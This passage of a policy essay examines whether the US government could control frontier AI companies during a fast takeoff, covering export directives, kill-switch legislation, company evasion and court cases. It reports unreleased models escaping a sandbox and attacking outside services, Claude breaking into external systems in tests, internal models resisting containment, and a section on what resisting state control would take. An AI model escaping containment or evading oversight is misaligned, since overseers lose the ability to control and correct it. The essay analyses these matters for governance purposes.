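The June directive also had some effect on work inside the company, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Axios reported that many of them needed access for their work. A longer ban could presumably have slowed Anthropic's research, but the directive did not require the company to stop training, hand over weights or let officials choose its experiments. Anthropic had much less to lose by obeying than a company would if officials ordered it to stop building AGI.

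### Whether the control lasted

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay by Michael Aaron Cody in Foreign Policy in Focus, draws the opposite lesson from the same events, arguing that the quick reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while other companies offered similar capabilities. The directive did not cover GPT-5.5. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, that model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. So for almost three weeks, Cody writes, the order did little for security, gave OpenAI an advantage and deprived American defenders of one of their better tools.

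In 2013, before the AI boom, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on software for breaking into computers. The definitions were so vague that they also covered the tools security researchers use to test their own systems. After researchers and industry protested, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for applying the controls. Officials face the same difficulty with a model that finds flaws in code, since defenders want to find those flaws as much as attackers do.

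Cody's argument is right about the particular jailbreak, which gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere, but it explains less well why the controls ended. Mythos completed the simulated attack more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the two were not equivalent. Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The public record doesn't show whether officials gave up on an order they couldn't sustain or lifted it because the filter gave them what they wanted.

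OpenAI did not force the government to exempt GPT-5.5 either. Lutnick could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, and OpenAI's behavior two weeks later suggests it would have complied. Kimi K2.7 is a better example for Cody, because its developer is in China and has no reason to obey the Commerce Department.

### Improvised authority

A third group of commentators accepted that the government had got its way but thought it lacked a proper system. The Cairo Review found no clear answer to who has the authority to decide whether a company may release a frontier model. In its account, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a process. It suggests that cloud providers may become regulators of a sort. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's models, has invested at least $13 billion in the company and supplied the warning that led to the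 models' removal from the market. A government that relies on such a firm for information depends on what the firm knows and chooses to share.

The day after the shutdown, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that it was further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau that stopped Fable was letting companies export high-end AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

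The legal basis was also new. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed the powers behind it for a model that the public uses over the internet. Bullock also raised the free-speech question from the encryption cases. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode doesn't show whether the directive would have survived a serious court challenge.

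A government can improvise and still have effective control, at least for a while. Improvising may even have helped in June, since officials did not have to wait for the executive order's framework to be ready. But a process that depends on who happens to be on the phone is hard to repeat, and other companies can now prepare for a similar letter.

### A task force and a kill switch

On 4 October Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days for its review, which will finish around the start of February 2027 if they run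 from the announcement. A three-month takeoff could begin and end within that time.

Congress is considering firmer powers over AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Lieu, who now chairs the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new Congress begins in January, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast,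 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut its systems down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Inspectors would check that the company had complied, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

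The bill would give the government clearer authority than it had in June, but probably wouldn't let it do what it did then. The secretary could act only after an incident such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The June episode, which the bill's sponsors cite, probably would not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak while testing the model and nobody reported any harm from it.

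The bill might also miss AGI, because it covers only companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On a plain reading, it would not cover a model that a company built and used only for its own research. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could try to close this gap then, but a fast takeoff might happen between updates.

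The fines might not deter a company close to AGI either. Defying an order throughout a three-month takeoff would cost at most about $1.8 billion, or 0.2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a company more if the court ruled in time.

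## Whether companies could evade a government that wants control

A company could resist government control without open defiance. It could keep its best models to itself, comply slowly or only on paper, move abroad, or win over the politicians who would have to give the order.

A company evades government control when officials think they are making a decision that the company is really making. Open, lawful resistance is different. When Anthropic would not change its terms for the Department of War in February, officials knew where the company stood and could decide how to respond. A company that asks for something in return for its cooperation is bargaining, which is not evasion either. But a government can lose control without any evasion. If a company says nothing about a model that no law covers, officials know as little as they would if it had broken a reporting rule.

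### Keeping models internal

Reviews before release do not cover internal models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily alongside Mythos 5 for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos brought earlier in the year.

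By November the gap seems to have widened. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. The most capable AI in the country would then fall outside the review that the June executive order set up. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

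State laws go a little further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal models. But these frameworks describe a company's procedures, and the public may still not hear about what goes wrong. In July, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. A sudden improvement in a model's ability to do research would be easier to hide than an attack, because there would be no victim to report it.

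Outside reviewers can provide limited help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. The reviewers thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

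The three METR reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. The review is therefore good evidence of how well Anthropic's argument holds up, but it could not have revealed anything that Anthropic left out of its report.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and can no longer veto what they publish, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The company can still remove confidential information. It removed a lot from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR was free to say when a removal mattered to its conclusions.

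Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories, has too few people for the job, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection matters most here because an AI company with something to hide could end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Ending the arrangement would itself warn officials, however.

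Large projects are hard to keep secret. Mills's sources talked despite working in an industry full of trade secrets, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies quitting in protest or going public in February. Companies also like to show off. An Anthropic mathematician presented an unreleased Claude model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Chip suppliers, electricity companies and cloud providers know roughly how much compute a laboratory has, and one cloud provider, Amazon, warned the government about Fable. But none of them can easily tell whether a data centre is serving customers or improving the next model.

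Employees can tell the government what their company is doing, so it matters whether the law protects them if they do. SB 53 protects those who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An engineer who just thought that officials ought to know how quickly research was speeding up might not qualify. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a bill in August, would extend protection to reports of dangers to national security and of security vulnerabilities in AI. It would probably cover more of the people who would notice a takeoff first, but they would still have to judge whether what they had seen was dangerous enough to qualify.

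A company probably could not hide for years that it had a much stronger model. For a few months, it might be able to hide how strong the model was, which could be long enough to evade government control in a fast takeoff.

### Partial compliance and delay

Officials rely heavily on the companies' own tests and reports. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to "game" any benchmarks regulators used. The closest public example of partial compliance in 2026 is probably Anthropic's sharing of Mythos beyond the list the administration had approved. Anthropic told officials about this itself, so it is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

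A company's reports can also be incomplete by accident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident came to light only because the company was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which is a good argument for inspection. But an incomplete report does not prove bad faith, so a company that left something out on purpose could plausibly call it a mistake.

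Disclosure can also be delayed without bad faith. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the assessment date. If a three-month takeoff had begun on 15 July, it would have ended before anyone outside could read that the models might have crossed the threshold.

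A government can shorten such delays with deadlines, daily fines and on-site inspectors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted some inspection of how they use AI internally, by taking part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Their participation was voluntary, however, and a government that wanted control would also need access to the companies that declined.

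Some orders are also much easier to check than others. In June, any customer could see within minutes that Fable was gone. If officials had told Anthropic to stop using AI to improve its next model, they would have needed to know what was running on its chips to check that it had complied. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules inside the United States today, without new technology. That is reasonable when executives expect to be caught, but they might not expect to be caught breaking an order about internal research.

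### Moving abroad

A company that wanted to leave a country could move its legal registration, its staff or its compute. Moving the registration is easiest but achieves the least, because a company registered in Abu Dhabi that keeps its researchers and chips in California is still within reach of the US government.

Staff can move abroad within weeks, but export controls make it illegal to take some of what they know with them. These controls are better at stopping file transfers than at stopping people from using their experience. A few dozen researchers who settled abroad could rebuild much of their work from memory if they had enough chips.

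Getting those chips would be the difficult part. Large data centres take a year or more to build, and the US government can refuse to license exports of the most advanced American-designed chips. It has less power over chips already abroad. It can withhold replacements, but it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host country's permission.

If a company moved abroad, the host government might take control of it instead, or its original government might try to keep control. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. A frontier laboratory would find it much harder to leave and would attract attention sooner, because Manus built its product on other companies' models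 and had no giant data centres to move.

A company is therefore unlikely to escape by suddenly moving abroad once officials have decided to act. A gradual move is more plausible. If a company builds each new data centre wherever electricity is cheap and permits come quickly, much of its compute may be abroad by the time its government wants control, even if the company never meant to escape.

### Lobbying and elections

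A company that persuades politicians not to impose controls has no need to evade them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Companies have many bills to lobby on. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce AI's harms.

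These sums are small for the companies involved. The $7.5 million is less than 0.001 per cent of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May, so the companies could spend far more if they felt seriously threatened.

They have spent more on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), had raised more than $125 million by February, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Amodei has donated to Public First, a rival network that favours tighter regulation. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections.

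Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. More than two fifths went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost in June. As public anger grew over data centres and jobs, the networks became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures, Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left.

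In November, the AI industry's super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $250 million, of which about $170 million came from cryptocurrency, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. Most of the combined money in competitive races went to backing candidates who lost.

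This counts against the idea that AI companies can simply buy a friendly Congress, but election results are an imperfect measure of influence. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' power in Congress comes from politicians' fear of them. Bores's defeat may have frightened other would-be regulators, even though nobody can show that the money caused it.

The AI companies also disagree about regulation. According to Fortune, groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, and groups that oppose it had spent $22 million. Some lobbying would increase government control, at least over competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with their own.

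A company can also keep decisions for itself by helping to write the law. Anthropic drafted its own AI bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Such influence is legal and partly public, and could limit a government more than hiding a model would.

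### When the state needs the company

A government will hesitate to punish a supplier that it cannot replace. The Department of War could be harsh in its dispute with Anthropic because a competitor was willing to supply a similar frontier model. The department stopped using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

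Competition protects the government only while the competing companies have similar capabilities. If one company began a fast takeoff and pulled far ahead, officials could still buy from the others, but would get a much weaker product. The leading company could then ask for major concessions in return for access, such as a promise not to interfere with its research. The government might hold back without being asked if the armed forces already depended on the company's models and generals were telling the president not to risk losing them.

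The events of June suggest that a government's dependence on a company gives the company some protection, though not much. The government was willing to cut off Mythos 5 altogether, but it let selected American organisations have the model back days before Fable 5 returned. A government that expected to need a model in an emergency could reduce its dependence by keeping a second supplier or holding a copy of the weights. The copy would soon be out of date, but the company could no longer threaten to switch everything off.

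### Open defiance by a company with AGI

In the most extreme case, a company builds AGI, receives an order to hand over control and refuses. Forethought expects the state to win such a contest because it starts with far more force. To have a chance, the company would need several things besides a capable model:

- **An AI that obeys the company.** Mills's sources describe the newest internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and OpenAI's models took over one of its own clusters in July. A company that relied on such a system to hold off the state might lose control of it too.
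- **Electricity and working chips.** Officials know where the large data centres are and can have the power cut off. The company would need enough compute that they could not reach or did not dare to disconnect.
- **People willing to break the law.** Most employees did not join to fight their own government. Automation would reduce the number the company needed, but somebody would still have to give the AI its instructions, and the police could arrest that person.
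- **A way to deter force.** The AI would have to be able to do something so harmful that officials would rather back down, and they would have to believe that the company would go through with it.
- **Enough time.** Until all of this was in place, the company would be as vulnerable as any other business.

A much more capable AI might help with each of these. It could run the project with fewer people, find more compute or persuade officials to wait. But power stations and chip factories take longer to build than software takes to improve, so even a company with superintelligent AI might depend for a while on infrastructure that the state could shut down. The government might still fail to act, either because it did not realise in time that it needed to or because it was too afraid of what the AI could do in response.

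The company would be much more likely to evade control if the government were divided. A president who wanted the AI for political purposes might shield the company from Congress, or an agency that relied on the company's models might refuse to help shut them down. The company would then have part of the state's force on its side, so it would not need an AI that could defeat all of that force.

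## Whether courts could block or delay government control

A company that is unwilling to defy its government openly can obey an order and challenge it in court. Judges could rule that officials lacked the power to issue the order, or suspend it while they decide. In a fast takeoff, the suspension could matter more than the final ruling. Court challenges are mainly a problem for democracies. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are very unlikely to stop it from taking control of an AI company.

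### Seizing a company without a law

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most American steel mills to prevent an imminent strike, although no law authorised this. The companies sued, and in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. It held that a president's orders need a basis in an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that being commander-in-chief did not entitle Truman to seize private property to keep production going.

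The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis. That power has since expired, so a president who seized an AI laboratory today would have even less legal authority. Youngstown is therefore a strong precedent against seizure by presidential order alone. It is much weaker against an order that cites a statute, because the dispute is then over what the statute allows, and Congress can pass a clearer one.

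In 2026, Anthropic used a Youngstown argument to challenge President Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using its products. The argument failed because, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked the constitutional authority to give this instruction. Telling agencies which software to use is very different from seizing private steel mills, which was the issue in Youngstown.

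### What the Defense Production Act can compel

In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting the company, analysed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He explains that what the Act allows depends on whether the government demands a product the company already makes or a new one.

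| Demand | Existing product? | Government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model already on sale | Yes | Well established |
| The same model without contractual limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favourable |
| A model retrained to remove its refusals | Probably not | Much weaker |

In the disputed case, the government could argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The Act's very broad language lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude. The regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

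Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording, under what is known as the major questions doctrine. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI had relied on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, but it might still lose.

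A government that wanted to control the development of AGI would have to tell a laboratory what to train and which experiments to run. Such orders are far more like an order to retrain a model than an order for priority access to an existing one, so the Defense Production Act gives the weakest authority for the orders the government would most need to issue. Officials might still be able to redirect chips under the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities, but governments have barely used this power since the Korean War, and courts have rarely had to define it.

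The government was still using the Act in October, after its main powers had been due to expire, which suggests that Congress extended them. Trump signed a memorandum on 22 October invoking the Act to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes plans to spend up to $150 million under it. These examples involve the power to spend, not the power to compel, but the two have normally expired and been renewed together. If a takeoff began during a lapse like the one in autumn 2025, officials would have to wait for Congress before they could compel anyone.

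Rozenshtein thought that Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic refused, and by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to an analysis in Lawfare, so no judge has ruled on it.

### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. AI companies protect their weights and training methods mainly as trade secrets, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1984 case about pesticide data that trade secrets can count as property. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), courts have struck down only one whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas.

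Elon Musk's company xAI has tried this argument against a California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a high-level description of their training data. It sued in December 2025, just before the law was due to take effect. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any actual secret. xAI appealed. A law that required companies to publish their training methods in detail would be easier to challenge in court.

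Takings claims are unlikely to stop a government from taking control, though. A company that reports a secret confidentially to officials still has the secret, and companies generally cannot block a taking if they can sue for compensation afterwards. Musser adds that the government may not have to pay for property it takes in an emergency. Without such an exception, the cost could be an obstacle, since Congress would have to find close to a trillion dollars for Anthropic alone.

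### Free speech

An AI company could argue that training is expression. If Anthropic's decisions about what Claude refuses to do are like an editor's decisions about what to print, ordering the company to remove those refusals would force it to express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in his encryption case protected source code that people can read, but people can hardly read model weights.

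A company can also claim that officials punished it for criticising them. It has to show only that its public statements were speech and led to the punishment, not that its model is speech. Anthropic won on this argument in California. But the argument works only if officials have left evidence of their motives. It might well fail if they issued the same order in neutral language and gave a technical justification.

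### Export-control orders

Courts have less power to review export controls than to review most other government decisions. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required steps. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on civilian exports, exempts decisions made under it from this review.

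A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or goes clearly beyond anything Congress authorised. If Anthropic had challenged the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, it could have argued, perhaps correctly, that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is not an export of the model. But judges rarely accept claims that an official has exceeded all legal authority, and this was the only type of claim Anthropic lost outright in California.

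Anthropic could also have ignored the directive and raised its objections when the government tried to punish it, but it would have risked criminal penalties. So it isn't surprising that the company negotiated instead. A government has a considerable legal advantage when it can plausibly describe its order as an export control. An order about how to train a model inside the United States would be much harder to describe that way.

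### Anthropic against the Department of War

The best test of what courts will do began as a contract dispute. In July 2025 the Department of War signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

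On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

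The formal notice came on 4 March in two letters, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One cited section 3252, a provision on military purchasing, and the other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act below). Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review actions under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

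In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott by contractors and the designation under section 3252. The injunction did not make the department buy anything from Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act until the court had ruled on it. The judges refused on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that the case raised difficult questions and that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they saw this loss as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

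For the next few months Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts but could still work with other agencies. Both courts then issued final rulings. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one.

### How two laws led to opposite results

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and a supplier is not an adversary just because it bargains stubbornly.

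The 2018 Act is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the judges wrote that even if its reasons are noble, the definition depends on what it does. They said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

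But the wording of the laws explains only part of the difference. The courts also disagreed on matters that had little to do with it:

- **Motive.** Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.
- **Notice.** Lin held that the government should have heard Anthropic's side before acting. The D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards.
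- **Technical control.** Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the department needs new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

This may be partly because the courts were judging somewhat different actions. Lin's case included the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth, along with a boycott that the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in the statute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal decision with fuller paperwork.

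The September ruling gives the government a powerful threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. The permission to act first and hear objections later would also help officials facing a fast takeoff. But the ruling only lets the department exclude Claude. It doesn't entitle the department to an unrestricted version or give officials any say in what Anthropic trains next.

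On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, and legal predictions in this dispute have a mixed record. For example, the Lawfare analysis that reported the end of the Defense Production Act threat also argued that the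 designation went beyond what the law allows, and so far only one of the two courts has agreed.

### Court time and takeoff time

By the standards of American litigation, both courts moved fast.

| Ruling | Days after Anthropic sued | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California injunction, 26 March | 17 | Suspended the ban, the boycott and one designation |
| D.C. Circuit order, 8 April | 30 | Left the other designation in force |
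| California final ruling, 27 August | 171 | Struck down what the injunction had suspended |
| D.C. Circuit final ruling, 25 September | 200 | Upheld the other designation |

If a one-week takeoff had begun on the day Anthropic sued, it would have ended before any of these rulings. A three-month takeoff would have ended after both interim decisions but well before either final one. A takeoff would have had to last at least seven months for both courts to finish before it ended, and the appeals would still have been going on. Youngstown was quicker, with the Supreme Court ruling 55 days after the seizure. Judges can also issue a temporary restraining order within days, and Rozenshtein thought Anthropic would seek one if the government used the Defense Production Act.

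In a fast takeoff, an interim court decision may be the only one that matters, and whoever wins it benefits from every later delay. Suppose the government orders a company to stop using AI to improve its next model. If the order stays in force during the case, officials can use the time to get a proper law through Congress, which might give them what they need even if they eventually lose the case. But if a judge suspends the order in the first week, the company can keep training, and a three-month takeoff could be over before an appeals court hears the case.

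Governments have often kept unlawful orders in force for a while. The steel companies won an injunction within about three weeks, but higher courts suspended it, so the government held the mills until the final ruling. The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, more than ten months after he announced the broadest of them, and the government kept collecting them in the meantime. A court can also find an order unlawful but leave it in force. In other cases that Lin cites, including one brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in government designations but sent them back for correction without cancelling them.

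An order can also do lasting damage before a judge suspends it. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, almost four weeks before the injunction. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a government contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. If officials had instead demanded a copy of the weights, the government would probably have kept what it learned from them even if a court later ruled against the order.

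The government obeyed Lin's injunction for more than five months. It appealed but never asked for an emergency suspension. That is mildly reassuring about the power of courts, though the injunction put very little burden on the government. An administration that believed it had weeks to stop a dangerous AI might be less willing to wait for the courts.

### Would judges defer in an emergency?

There are good reasons to expect judges to give way to the government. They know less than officials about military threats and often cannot see the intelligence. Wrongly blocking an order could also do enormous harm, whereas wrongly allowing one loses a company money. The D.C. Circuit reasoned roughly this way in April about the supply of a chatbot, so it would presumably lean further towards the government if officials said the country's survival was at stake.

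Judges may also treat AI's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the government. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so the same reasoning could justify action against any AI company.

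But judges have sometimes refused to defer even in wartime. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman even though he argued that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers in Korea. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but still examined its evidence, which was a four-page memo. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party, emailed the company two days later to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Within weeks, agencies were discussing how to use Mythos.

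Lin's ruling shows how a government can lose a court's deference by acting as though it does not believe in the danger it describes. In a real takeoff, officials might have alarming test results to show a judge, and would probably not be negotiating a purchase from the company at the same time. But they would be in a hurry, and might not document their reasons well. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and a record that thin would be hard to defend in any court able to review it properly.

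Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what officials may order and what happens while a company objects. The AI Kill Switch Act would do some of this for shutdowns by keeping an order in force while a company asked for reconsideration.

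## Whether research in many countries defeats one government's control

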